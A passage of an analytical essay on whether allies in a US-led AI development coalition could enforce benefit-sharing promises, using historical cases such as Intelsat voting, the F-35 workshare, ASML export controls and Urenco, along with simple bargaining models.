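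Such an interruption does more harm when the technology is advancing quickly. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Reed (2026) in an interview that a few months' delay might matter little for a new material if a factory needs two years to start producing it anyway. He expects the same delay to matter far more once AI and automated manufacturing speed each other up.

Washington may also try to limit what allies build for themselves. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, in which the State Department tells countries that signing up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of the United States. The immediate target seems to be a Chinese organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. But the wording is broad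 enough to make allies wonder whether they could run a joint project of their own.

A frontier model built by allied democracies would be the closest equivalent to the British bomb. Leicht estimates that a group of them could build a competitive one for about $500 billion over four years, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion, but he doubts that they will. In 1947 Britain had a stockpile of uranium that the Americans wanted and scientists who had worked on the American bomb. The allies would need about three million advanced American chips, and at first they would probably need American AI systems to help write the code. The United States, whose unreliability gave them a reason to start, could refuse to supply either.

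## Can members enforce the promise by leaving?

Members of an AI coalition who felt cheated could leave and take their money, machines and people with them. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an unhappy customer or member can either complain or leave, and that complaints carry more weight when the other side fears losing the person who complains. But leaving achieved very little in one of the cases that prompted the book. Nigeria's state railway kept losing freight to lorries and hardly improved, because the government covered its losses. The shippers who cared most about good service left first, so the railway also lost the customers most likely to complain.

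A threat to leave works only if the departure would hurt the leader more than keeping the promise would. A leader with enough income of its own would be in much the same position as the railway, and might even be pleased to see its most demanding partner go.

Members must also be able to withstand the consequences of leaving, or the leader won't believe they would go. Suppose an ally's promised share is worth 60 to it, and its best alternative outside the coalition is worth 50. If the United States would punish it for leaving by taking away 25, leaving is worth only 25. The leader can then cut the ally's share from 60 to just above 25, and the ally would still do better to stay. The leader can therefore take back most of what it promised, and the ally's main protection is a better alternative outside the coalition.

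### What members could take with them

A member that leaves can withhold future contributions, such as next year's chips, but it cannot recover the chips already running in American data centres or the models trained on them. There seem to be no published measurements of how soon each loss would hurt the leader, so the timings below are rough estimates based on how a leader would use each input.

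| What members could withdraw | Main suppliers | How soon the leader would feel it | What the leader would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on chips | Netherlands, with German optics | A year or more, but sooner if repair engineers leave too | Machines already installed |
| AI chips | Taiwan | Months, as orders in progress run out | Chips already installed |
| Memory chips | South Korea | Months | Memory already installed, and American suppliers |
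| Capital | All members | At the next round of funding | Everything the money has bought |
| Researchers | All members | Gradually, over months | Models and methods they worked on |
| Data-centre sites | Host countries | At once | Copies of the models held elsewhere |
| Markets | Europe, Japan and others | Weeks, as payments stop | Sales at home |
| Diplomatic support | All members | Only when a dispute arises | Agreements already made |

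Stopping chip deliveries would cut off the flow of new chips but leave the existing stock in place. Suppose the United States has 10 million AI chips and expects to add another 10 million next year. If deliveries stop, it ends the year with half the computing power it planned. That would be a serious loss in a close race with China, but it would matter much less if the chips it already had were running AI that could design better AI or help build a domestic chip industry.

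A halt to new lithography machines would take longer to hurt, because they must be installed and used to make chips before anyone can train a model on those chips. Withdrawing the engineers who maintain existing machines would be a quicker threat, since some repairs require skills that people learn only on the job. But most of the advanced machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, not the United States, so a Dutch walkout would first hurt two other suppliers whose support the Dutch would need.

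Losing the best machines also wouldn't stop chip production. According to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), the Chinese firm SMIC makes near-frontier chips with older machines, at an estimated 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's cost and with as few as 20 percent of the chips usable. The United States could afford the extra cost more easily than China can, but it would struggle to get millions of chips this way. The older machines come mainly from the Netherlands too, and Japan's Nikon is the only competitor.

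Withdrawing capital is a weaker threat. Brookings reports that five American technology companies may invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI, while the European Union and its members are offering up to 10 billion euros of public money for large AI computing centres. Researchers may be worth more to the leader than money, but governments can't easily order them home. Anton Leicht also told Reed that coding agents already make up much of the talent at frontier laboratories.

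Tom Davidson, writing in Forethought's newsletter, advises middle powers (advanced economies other than the United States and China) to use frontier AI heavily so that AI companies would lose more by cutting them off. But heavy use also makes it harder to leave because, as Brookings points out, users' data builds up inside the supplier's systems and their workers learn skills that only those systems use. Suddenly ending the service would hurt a hospital more than it would hurt the company supplying its AI.

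A member that leaves usually can't take back what it has already contributed. The main exception is a data centre on its own soil, where the host government can cut the power or seize the chips. Davidson suggests that allies build such centres in partnership with AI companies in return for guaranteed access. This would give a host some immediate leverage, provided the leader couldn't move the work elsewhere.

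### The Dutch and their machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) think this gives Europe "great leverage" in chip supply chains. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tests that view by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials about talks between 2022 and 2024, in which the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop selling ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines to China.

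The Dutch appeared to gain time, but Dylan found that the Dutch and American governments had agreed the timetable in advance. They reached a deal in January 2023, and the Dutch introduced controls in June but allowed ASML to continue some shipments until January 2024. China's share of sales of these machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. The Dutch revoked licences early after the Americans objected to the volume of shipments. In October 2023 the United States also extended its own rules to less advanced Dutch machines, and the Netherlands brought its controls into line in September 2024.

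Washington had a stronger tool available throughout, a rule that lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. One former official called it a "pistol on the table". Officials said they held back mainly to protect their alliances, and partly because they worried that allies would redesign their products without American parts. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

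ASML's dependence on the United States helps explain this. It makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego and builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If the Dutch stopped deliveries, Washington could make it very hard for ASML to build more machines. The United States could also put pressure on the Netherlands through finance or defence.

Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if it controls something the leading power cannot easily replace, would lose less than the leading power from a cutoff, and could survive retaliation long enough. The second condition may be too strict, because a country with more at stake might accept a larger loss than it inflicted, as small countries sometimes do in wars.

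The Dutch had fairly little at stake in 2023. They risked losing sales to China, but nobody was threatening to shut them out of frontier AI, so their caution doesn't prove that they would give way over something more important. Still, it suggests that owning a scarce machine won't deter a leader unless the owner looks willing to stop supplying it. An American government that cared less about alliances than President Biden's might have used its strongest means of pressure sooner.

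The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang have measured how much influence countries can gain by threatening to disrupt trade. They find that the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, and China more, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Their result covers trade as a whole, so it is weak evidence about a dispute over a few specialised machines.

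### Specialising for a stronger partner

In 1988 a retired Canadian judge, Marjorie Bowker, campaigned against a free trade agreement with the United States. Either country could cancel it on six months' notice, and some supporters said Canada could leave if it disliked the results. Bowker replied that by then Canadian firms would have rebuilt their factories to serve American customers. The United States could threaten to cancel whenever it wanted a concession, while Canada would be afraid to.

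McLaren (1997), in *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade*, turned Bowker's argument into a model. A small country and a large one can each make two goods. Workers choose which good to make and cannot switch later. The two governments then negotiate over trade, and if the talks fail, each sets the tariffs that suit it best.

Suppose a worker in the small country can make either four units of its export or one unit of the other good, while a worker in the large country can make one unit of either. People in both countries spend half their income on each good. If the small country expects a tariff war, it does no better than it would alone, and each person there has a standard of living of, say, 2. Unconditional free trade would raise that to 4.

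Workers who expect the talks to succeed all move into the export industry. The small country then makes none of the other good, so if the talks fail it must trade on almost any terms. The large country could use tariffs to capture half the value of the small country's output, and the rest would be nearly worthless to people who had almost none of the other good. An agreement keeps that second half from being wasted, and the two governments split it evenly. Each person in the small country ends up with 1, half of what they would have had alone. The formulas in McLaren (1994), the working-paper version, imply that this small country gains from expecting an agreement only if its workers can make more than sixteen units of the export instead of four.

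An ally could weaken its own bargaining position before anyone broke a promise. When the Netherlands restricted ASML's sales to China, it gave up some of its ability to play customers off against each other and tied its industry more closely to America's side. A country that closed its own AI laboratories because American models were better and cheaper would make a similar mistake. McLaren finds that a small country can do better by supporting the industry that competes with its imports, even though this looks wasteful. For an ally, that might mean paying to keep its own model in service even if it is second-rate.

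The result applies less well to a supplier with a monopoly. McLaren's small country is so small that losing it would barely affect the large one, and it exports something the large country can make for itself. The Netherlands fits this description less well than a country that hosts data centres or makes ordinary components. It would come to fit only as the United States found substitutes for ASML's machines.

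### Turning to China

Nobody knows whether the United States or China will develop superintelligence first, and Davidson's plan is built around that uncertainty. He wants middle powers to help the United States and secure continued access to frontier AI in return, including for their armed forces. If the United States refuses, he thinks they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He considers this the only credible alternative to depending on American goodwill, because middle powers would find it very hard to catch up with a model of their own.

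The threat to leave is strong because a member could supply China instead of the United States. If ten lithography machines go to China instead of to factories that supply America, the American side has ten fewer and China has ten more, so the gap between them changes by twenty. But the threat works only while the race is close. Davidson expects middle powers to lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, so he urges them to make their demands early. He also suggests kill switches on American data centres to protect the bargain later.

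He admits that his proposal is well outside what politicians would currently consider. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for protection, partly against China, so they could hardly make the threat convincing. China would have the same reasons to break its promises once it no longer needed its new partners. An ally that switched sides might get better terms for a few years, but it would still depend on a much stronger country.

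Leicht was more hopeful about staying between the two powers in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, an essay published in July 2025. Leicht thought middle powers might be able to deal with both if the race was mainly about selling AI. If it was mainly military, they would have to choose a patron and make themselves too useful to cut off. The export order of June 2026, which briefly barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, looks more like the military case.

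### Building an alternative

In June 2026 Leicht still preferred a division of labour in which the United States builds the models and its allies supply what those models need to be useful. An AI may design a drug, but someone has to test and manufacture it. He wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to control steps like these. The summary Reed published with the interview concedes that the United States would still have more leverage, and a reason to build the same industries at home.

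The only sure protection Leicht sees is a frontier model that the allies own, a $500 billion project that he doubts they will attempt. Davidson and Leicht agree on what allies should do first but disagree about the fallback. Davidson's could begin with a phone call to Beijing but would require trusting China. Leicht's would leave the allies in control, but it would take about four years, which would give the United States plenty of time to interfere.

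Leicht expects Washington to put pressure on members that try to leave. He told Reed that, besides withholding chips and coding agents, it could impose tariffs on unrelated goods or share less intelligence, including on Ukraine, and that no clever AI policy can solve this problem. Brookings expects similar pressure even on a more modest allied effort, and recommends stockpiling chips and buying from several suppliers.

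The plans under way are much smaller. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and factories, intends to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Leicht's project would need roughly three million, though of an older type. The first of the European Union's large AI computing centres probably won't open until mid-2028. Brookings thinks Europe could learn from Airbus, which had its own capital, was responsible for delivering aircraft, and had binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X was a European attempt to build shared cloud infrastructure. It had little money, spread responsibility among many members, and never produced a competitor to the American companies.

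Europe has ended a dependence on the United States before by building its own alternative. In 1967 France and West Germany agreed to develop two communications satellites called Symphonie, which they planned to launch on a European rocket, Europa. The rocket kept failing, and its sponsors abandoned it in 1973. France and West Germany had to turn to the United States, which agreed to launch the satellites on the understanding that they would be experimental and would not compete commercially with Intelsat. The first was launched in December 1974.

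By then European governments had decided to develop another rocket, Ariane, with France paying most of the cost. It first flew in December 1979, more than six years after the decision, and in 1983 it launched a satellite for Intelsat itself. American officials could no longer limit how Europeans used their satellites by refusing to launch them.

This was a success, but it doesn't show that an outside option wins better terms from a leader. In 1971, before anyone had approved Ariane, the United States accepted the loss of its majority in Intelsat. The Europeans also never left Intelsat, so they kept a working service while they built the rocket. An AI coalition might not let members build an alternative while they still belong to it, since MacAskill's draft treaty bars them from training large models outside the project without permission.

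Delay would be a bigger problem. A rocket that arrived six years late could still launch satellites, and its customers cared more about price and reliability than about the newest design. But an allied AI model that late might be useless against a leader whose AI had been improving itself. France could also draw on its own missile programme for engineers and engines, whereas the allies would have to buy chips from American companies.

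Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a much cheaper alternative. Brookings says that Chinese models close to the frontier cost very little to obtain, and that middle powers could fall back on them if they lost access to American systems. Once a government has a copy, nobody can take it back. Chatham House adds that countries can adapt several of these models to avoid depending on a single supplier, though this takes skilled staff and contracts that make switching possible.

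But a downloaded model becomes outdated as better ones come out. Its developers could stop publishing new versions, and Leicht suggested in 2025 that even China might have to hold models back if they became too easy to misuse. Having open-weight models to fall back on would reduce the harm to members from a broken promise, but it would do little to increase what the leader would lose by breaking it.

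### Leaving together

Most members would be easy to replace if they left on their own. If Canada withdrew its money, another investor could provide the funds, and if Germany closed its market, the leader would still have the rest of Europe. Members have leverage mainly when they act together, which gives the leader a reason to divide them.

Suppose the leader owes five allies 8 each, or 40 in total. It would lose 60 if all five left, so it keeps its promise. Now suppose two of them supply things it can't replace, while it would lose only 5 if the other three left. The leader offers the two important allies 12 each to stay and stops paying the rest. It now gives up 29, 24 in payments and 5 in losses, instead of 40. The two are better off than before, at least until the leader renegotiates and they no longer have the other three to back them. The allies therefore have their own commitment problem,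 because each important supplier would have to promise to refuse a better offer.

The United States already appears to prefer separate deals. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes Washington dealing directly with individual European countries, starting with the Netherlands because of ASML, and argues that Europe loses bargaining power by running 27 separate industrial policies. In 1964, by contrast, the Europeans insisted on negotiating over Intelsat as a group.

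Pax Silica is the closest thing to an AI coalition that exists. It is an American-led group focused on the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and models. Its first members, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain and Australia, signed a declaration in Washington in December 2025. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, according to Brookings, including the European Union, which joined in June after France initially objected. The declaration is not binding and contains no promise to share the gains.

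It may still affect what a member would lose by leaving. The Elcano Royal Institute interprets it as dividing countries into allies, who help make the technology, and clients, who only buy it. If supplies ran short, allies would be supplied first, so a member that left could drop from ally to client. The Institute also expects the United States to resist the rise of any new ASML or TSMC outside its circle, which would make it harder for the others to gain new leverage.

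The allies could respond by forming a bloc within the coalition. Chatham House says that such groups work best when their members face a common threat, trust one another and can enforce discipline, and that small groups may coordinate more easily than large ones. Brookings proposes a rule that could help with discipline. Countries that supplied money, technology or guaranteed orders would have rights to shared computing power and models only while they kept contributing. A country tempted by an American offer would then risk losing those rights if it accepted. But the bloc would first need computing power and models valuable enough that members would not want to lose access to them.

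Countries also hesitate to act first, because an early mover faces retaliation alone. To avoid this, a proposed pact among middle powers would take effect only once its signatories account for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. They would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software, refuse AI services from countries outside the pact, and jointly impose heavier penalties if anyone crossed agreed limits. The pact is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, so it has no provisions for sharing it. Its members would be satisfied if the leader stopped work, but members of a sharing coalition want the work to continue, so any threat to halt it also threatens their own gains.

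The delayed start would suit a sharing coalition, but the coalition would need different thresholds. The eight partners of the United States in MacAskill's draft have about 5% of the world's people, so they would need India or many other countries to join before they could act. Leverage over an AI leader depends much less on population than on control of what the leader needs. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have under 3% of the world's people, but a pact that took effect once those four had signed would cover most of the machines, chips and memory that the United States would find hardest to replace.

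## Do stakes based on usage or workshare give weaker members leverage?

Most allies would rather stay in an AI coalition than leave it, so they would want leverage over the leader from inside. Earlier joint ventures offered two kinds of stake that might provide it. Intelsat gave members votes and ownership based on how much they used the satellites. The F-35 fighter programme gives members' companies part of the manufacturing. The leverage from either kind of stake depends on what its holder could stop or take away if the leader broke its word. A country with the only factory for an essential part may be able to halt the whole project, whereas 5% of the votes may not be enough to stop anything.

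### How Intelsat turned telephone calls into votes

In 1964 nobody had used the satellites yet, so the founders estimated each member's share from its international telephone traffic. Forethought explains that they also counted domestic calls longer than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The agreement that the UK Foreign Office published gave the United States 61.0% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each.

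Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, which looks like a slip for 61.0%. New members could together receive up to 17% of the votes, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. A 61.0% share would then fall to about 50.6%, close to the 50.5% floor Forethought gives, but a 60.1% share would fall to 49.9% and leave the United States without a majority.

| Group | Votes in 1964 | Votes once new members held 17% |
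|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European members | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone, but it needed the support of members with another 12.5 points on fourteen major matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and the charge to users. If sixty days passed without agreement, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for some decisions about the first satellites and global coverage. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points. According to Forethought, the United States had insisted on including those three countries as a counterweight to the Europeans.

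At first, the Europeans could block a major decision if they all voted together. But if they objected to the design of the global system, the United States could wait sixty days and go ahead with the support of the other three. The Europeans' position weakened further as the organisation grew. Once new members held 12.5% of the votes, the United States could pass any major decision with their support, even if every other founder objected. Forethought reports that members in fact took most decisions unanimously, so the voting thresholds may have mattered mainly through their effect on bargaining.

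The allies could withhold some things the United States wanted, such as approval of the fee that COMSAT, the American company managing the system, received for its work. The sixty-day rule did not apply to that decision. But a veto only stops the leader from doing something new, so it does not help much when the leader breaks a promise by doing nothing, for example by failing to pass on money. COMSAT collected the charges from users and credited the members with their shares, so the money reached an American company first.

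Leaving would have made matters worse for the remaining allies, because the other members took over a departing member's votes in proportion to their own. If Britain had left in 1964, the American share would have risen from 61.0% to 66.6%. A member that left also still owed everything due, plus a sum towards contracts already signed, and the agreement did not provide for a refund.

### The leader as its own best customer

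The definitive treaty of 1971, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces, tied each member's share of ownership to its actual use of the satellites. A member that used more also had to provide more of the capital. This rule suited a telephone network because the United States could hardly increase its international traffic without increasing another country's.

AI has no such link, and the leader has a particularly strong reason to use the joint system for developing better AI. Suppose a project has 100 units of computing power. The United States uses 60, half of them for AI research, and its partners use the other 40. A few years later, everyone's ordinary use has doubled, while American research use has grown tenfold. The United States now uses 360 units out of 440, or 82%. Its partners use 80 units, but their share has fallen from 40% to 18%.

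A usage rule would therefore take votes from the partners as the leader pulled ahead, without anyone breaking the treaty. The rule might also make them sell part of their ownership. If the price were based on what the data centres cost to build, not on future profits, the partners would be selling cheaply just before the project became most valuable.

The 1971 Intelsat treaty contains two possible remedies. One is a limit on votes, like the 40% cap that reduced American influence. The other is to count only some kinds of use toward votes. Intelsat counted public telephone and similar services between countries, and certain domestic services, such as those between parts of a country separated by sea. Other uses affected a member's ownership share but gave it no extra votes.

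An AI treaty could likewise leave out computing power used for AI research. In the example, the American share of the remaining use would stay at 43% despite the growth. But American operators would probably keep the records, and a research team could easily describe its experiments as ordinary software development. A leader that expected its advantage to grow would also have less reason to accept either remedy than the United States had in 1971.

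### What a dependent user can withhold

If votes follow use, the leader can reduce a member's vote by restricting its service. Intelsat's rules gave some protection against this. Under the interim terms, the committee of members decided how much satellite capacity each station received. The definitive treaty required the same price for everyone for the same type of service, and a member that used nothing still kept a small minimum share.

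An AI coalition could copy those rules, but compliance would be harder to check. A telephone company notices when a circuit goes dead, but a customer of an AI service may not know that it is getting slower answers or an older model than customers in the leading country.

In Forethought's newsletter, Davidson advises using frontier AI heavily so that a cut-off would cost AI companies more. This advice is reasonable but limited. A company that earned $40 billion a year abroad would lobby hard against an order to stop serving foreigners, and so would its shareholders.

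Its loss would depend on what else it could do with its computers. If they stood idle, it would lose nearly all of the $40 billion, because it would save only on things such as electricity. But if American customers were waiting for computing power and would pay 90% of the foreign price, it would lose only $4 billion. An AI company can move capacity from one customer to another almost at once, whereas Intelsat could not have sold an unused Paris circuit to somebody calling Chicago.

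Foreign customers would thus have more leverage when computing power was plentiful than when it was scarce. It might be very scarce during rapid AI progress, because the leader could use every spare chip for research. Dropping foreign customers might then even help the leader move faster.

The government ordering a cut-off would also suffer little itself, beyond lost taxes and complaints from business. Companies would have more influence over that decision in a competitive private market than as contractors to a joint project. So Davidson's argument is strongest when AI is sold as an ordinary commercial service, which is also when allies have least reason to fear the leader.

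Davidson also suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies, once those companies go public, in return for guaranteed access. The shares could be a good investment, but an unhappy shareholder can only sell them to someone else, and the company keeps the money it raised. The protection would come almost entirely from the access guarantee, which an American export order might override.

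### Could the United States pass a two-thirds vote alone?

MacAskill's draft treaty bases votes on equity, which is better than basing them on use because a member would keep its votes even if it lost access to the models. But whether those votes could stop the United States depends on a detail that his note leaves open.

According to Forethought, major decisions need a two-thirds majority, including when to release a model, which company develops it, what basic rules it must follow, how to enforce the agreement and whether to amend the treaty. The United States holds 52% of the equity, the other founders 15% and states in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% is for sale, but only countries may vote with it.

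The note also says that the United States gets 52% of the votes. That figure is correct only if non-voting shares still count towards the total. If the 23% went to companies and were excluded from the total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions alone.

| Who buys the 23% | Votes in the total | American share | Could it pass a major decision alone? |
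|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, whose shares still count | 100 | 52% | No |
| Companies, whose shares drop out | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| States buy 1 point, and company shares drop out | 78 | 66.7% | Yes, if exactly two thirds is enough |
| States buy 2 points, and company shares drop out | 79 | 65.8% | No |
| States buy everything | 100 | 52% | No |

Selling only two points to voting states would therefore end American control over major decisions. But the project would sell the 23% in stages, so nobody would own it at first. If only issued shares counted, the United States would start with 67.5%, even if other states later bought every remaining share. Some of the most important choices, such as which company builds the models and what rules the models follow, would probably come early.

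It is also unclear whether states in good standing would vote with their 10%. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and these states are not members. Without their votes, the United States could start with 52 out of 67, or almost 78%. Other voting states would then have to buy more than 11 points before the United States lost its two-thirds majority.

The allies would have a veto only under the opposite method of counting, which keeps shares bought by companies in the total. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77 of the 100 votes could support a proposal, and the United States would need 14.7 of the 25 votes held by the other founders and the states in good standing. If the eight other founders held equal shares, any six of them could block a major decision.

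MacAskill's summary and his table of proposals also require two thirds of the founding members to agree. The United States would then need the support of five of the other eight founders, and any four could block it, regardless of how equity was counted. This is the only condition that would restrain a United States with 67.5% of the votes, but the draft treaty omits it and requires only two thirds of the vote share.

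The omission may well be an oversight. The footnotes in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, do not resolve it either. But it matters because amending the treaty counts as a major decision, so under the draft text a United States with 67.5% of the votes could rewrite the agreement without any partner's consent. To prevent this, a future draft would have to put the founders' condition in the treaty itself and apply it to any change to that condition.

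Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with 52%. They may include when to pay out profits, which is not on the list of major decisions, though that list may be incomplete. If the profit was $100 billion, the United States might vote to spend it all on new data centres. The other shareholders would still own their $48 billion on paper, but they would receive no cash that year, and half of the new computing power would be in the United States.

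Allies could reduce this risk by writing a minimum payout into the treaty. But even a clear veto would only stop the project from making a decision. American officials who lost the vote could still enter an American data centre, unless the hardware enforced the result.

### Turkey and the F-35

Work in a member's own factories is more tangible than a vote, but Intelsat gave its members only a weak claim to it. If bids were similar in quality, price and delivery time, the managers tried to divide contracts among members roughly in proportion to their voting shares. A European company that could not match an American bid had no right to the work, so the arrangement gave the least to the countries that most needed help to catch up.

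The F-35 programme, on which Belfield based his proposed AI partnership, spread the work more widely. Turkey joined in 2002 and planned to buy 100 aircraft. Its companies came to make more than 900 parts, including cockpit displays, sections of the fuselage and pieces of the landing gear. They were the only suppliers of a few of these parts.

In July 2019 Turkey began receiving the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. The United States had warned that the system's radar could help Russia learn how to detect the F-35, and within a week it announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme. The Pentagon estimated that moving Turkey's work to other suppliers would cost $500 million to $600 million. It also said Turkey would lose about $9 billion in future orders.

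Those figures make the relationship look more one-sided than it was. The $9 billion was revenue. At a 10% profit margin, Turkish companies would have earned $900 million from it, which is not many times the American cost. Turkey would also lose jobs and skills, but the United States could not replace Turkish parts as quickly as it had planned. It intended to stop most purchases from Turkey by early 2020 but kept buying parts until about 2022.

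So Turkey's workshare delayed a complete break by about three years, but it did not keep Turkey in the programme. The Americans had started looking for other suppliers in 2018, before the Russian equipment arrived. Meanwhile, Turkish companies kept delivering parts and being paid for them. Stopping would have lost them that income, angered the other partners and perhaps brought heavier sanctions.

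Turkey was also a customer, but this gave it little protection. The United States kept the first aircraft built for Turkey from leaving the country, and the U.S. Air Force later bought eight that Turkey had ordered. Turkey then sought a refund of about $1.4 billion that it said it had paid.

Turkey bought the Russian system after repeated warnings, and the American security concern was plausible, so this was not a case of a leader cheating a loyal partner to keep more for itself. Turkish officials argued that the agreement gave no partner the power to expel another. But the remaining partners, who each had their own aircraft and contracts to protect, did not rescue Turkey and eventually continued under a new agreement without it.

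Britain, the largest foreign partner, had more success with an earlier threat. In 2006 it told the United States it would not buy the aircraft unless it could operate and maintain them independently, and the United States gave assurances that satisfied it. Britain's leverage came more from the order it had not yet placed than from the parts British companies were making. Even so, the Pentagon said in 2009 that it would not give any partner the aircraft's software source code. An AI project could easily follow the same pattern, with the allies sharing the work and the leader holding the model weights.

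### A plant in each country

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together for enriching uranium. The British government, the Dutch government and German energy companies each own a third of the resulting company, Urenco. It has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, and a newer one in New Mexico. Each plant provides between a fifth and a third of Urenco's total capacity.

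If two of the partners broke their agreement with the third, the third would still have a working plant, trained staff and centrifuges that can run for decades. The other two would lose a large part of the group's joint output. Iran's position in Eurodif was much weaker because its shares gave it a claim on a plant that only France controlled.

A host can also use its position in smaller disputes. In the late 1970s, many Dutch politicians objected to a Urenco contract to supply Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Dutch government pressed its partners for stricter safeguards before it let the deal proceed. It could delay the deal, but Britain had a plant that might have done some of the work instead.

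Urenco's partners may have stayed together for reasons other than physical control. Germany had no large enrichment plant of its own until Gronau opened in 1985, yet Britain and the Netherlands did not push it out before then. The three countries were allies of fairly similar strength, and none of them was about to gain a decisive lead. Local plants would have made breaking the agreement less attractive, but perhaps none of the partners was seriously tempted to break it.

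Spreading the plants also helped to spread the technology. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. A leader in AI could cite this case as a reason not to let eight allies hold copies of a model. The security concern might be justified even if the leader was using it as an excuse.

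Urenco's plant in New Mexico lets the United States host uranium centrifuges without learning how to make them. The centrifuges arrive sealed, and the Americans who operate the plant are not allowed to study how they work. The American government could shut the plant down immediately, but it would take considerable effort to build another from what it found there. An ally that hosted AI equipment on similar terms could interrupt the work but not continue it alone.

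### How long would the leader need the work?

Workshare gives a member leverage if the project continues to need the work, nobody else can soon take it over, and the member can physically stop it. Turkey could have stopped its factories, and the programme needed new parts every month. But other companies could learn to make those parts, so Turkey's leverage was temporary.

The length of that limit determines how large a promise the work can protect. Suppose a stoppage costs the leader c a year, starting a year after it breaks its promise and lasting until it has replaced the work T years later. With a discount factor of 0.9 again, the largest yearly payment that the member can secure is

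0.9c × (1 − 0.9^T)

When the loss is 20 a year, the member can secure up to 18 a year if its work can't be replaced, about 8.4 if replacement takes six years, and about 3.4 if it takes two. A member promised 8 a year would therefore be safe if replacement took six years, but would lose most of its protection if AI helped the leader replace its work in two.

Even this may overstate the ally's leverage, because the leader can prepare before it breaks the promise. If the leader secretly spends six years developing another supplier, the ally may not discover that its leverage is gone until the payments stop.

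If the project built AGI, a member could not rely for long on its workers' rare skills for leverage, but it could still control a factory, a site or a supply of materials. The table gives rough judgements of how soon AI could replace or move each type of work, but the timing is uncertain.

| Work assigned to a member | How AI could replace or move it | What the member could still stop |
|---|---|---|
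| Writing and testing software | Early, since all of it happens on computers | Very little |
| Checking models for danger | Quickly for routine tests | A release, if it needs the member's approval |
| Designing chips | Probably well before it could build a factory | Future designs, until another team catches up |
| Making advanced chips and memory | Slowly, because factories and equipment take years | New supplies |
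| Repairing chipmaking machines | Slowly, until robots and new technicians have the skill | Production that depends on those machines |
| Running a data centre | Quickly for the operators, but the building stays where it is | The computing power at that site |
| Testing medicines and making products | Partly, but trials and factories still take time | Use and sales of those products |

Software and testing would appeal to an ally as contributions because they need less capital than a chip factory and bring highly paid jobs, but they would give it the weakest protection. Chipmaking and repairs would protect it for longer because AI would need equipment and practical experience as well as good instructions to take them over.

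Davidson therefore advises middle powers to build factories, robots, batteries, solar panels and semiconductors. AI will probably make all of these more productive, and the leader may want their output. Robots are a slightly weaker choice, because an ally that sold the United States enough of them would help it build competing factories sooner. Goods that wear out, or machines that need regular parts and repairs, would protect the ally better.

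A country might gain less than it expects from having a company within its borders. One reader of Davidson's article pointed out that Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm are still British companies, and suggested that Britain could take them over in an emergency. A takeover would give Britain offices, patents and perhaps some research in progress. But Britain could not force researchers to work well for new owners, and it would not control models running on computers abroad. Manufacturers would also keep the Arm designs they already had.

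The location of the work is particularly important for Taiwan. MacAskill suggests in a footnote that Taiwan might receive equity at a reduced price in return for providing chip factories. If the factories stayed in Taiwan, it would have both shares and something the project needed. Building them in the United States would move Taiwan's strongest source of leverage into the leader's territory, and the discount might not make up for that loss.

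Taiwan could still have good reasons to agree, such as American protection or a better market. The leader would also have good reasons to ask, since an earthquake or a Chinese blockade could stop production in Taiwan, and any sensible project would want a second factory somewhere safer. Allies would find it hard to oppose this precaution, even if they knew it would also make them easier to replace.

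## Can the terms be written to survive renegotiation?

Before moving any chip factories to the United States, Taiwan could demand a written guarantee, such as a fixed share of the project's profit for thirty years. Once the factories were running, an American government might ask to reopen the guarantee, and Taiwan would have lost its best means of refusing. Careful drafting can affect how much Taiwan has received by then and how much it still has to hand over, but it cannot restore its bargaining power.

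### A power plant beside a coal mine

Parties reopen agreements partly because nobody can write one that covers everything. Oliver Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017) gives the example of a power plant that opens next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract with it. The contract fixes the quantity, price and quality of the coal, but it can't list every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig and more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The mine can now charge a high price for cleaner coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere might cost the plant even more. Economists call this *hold-up*.

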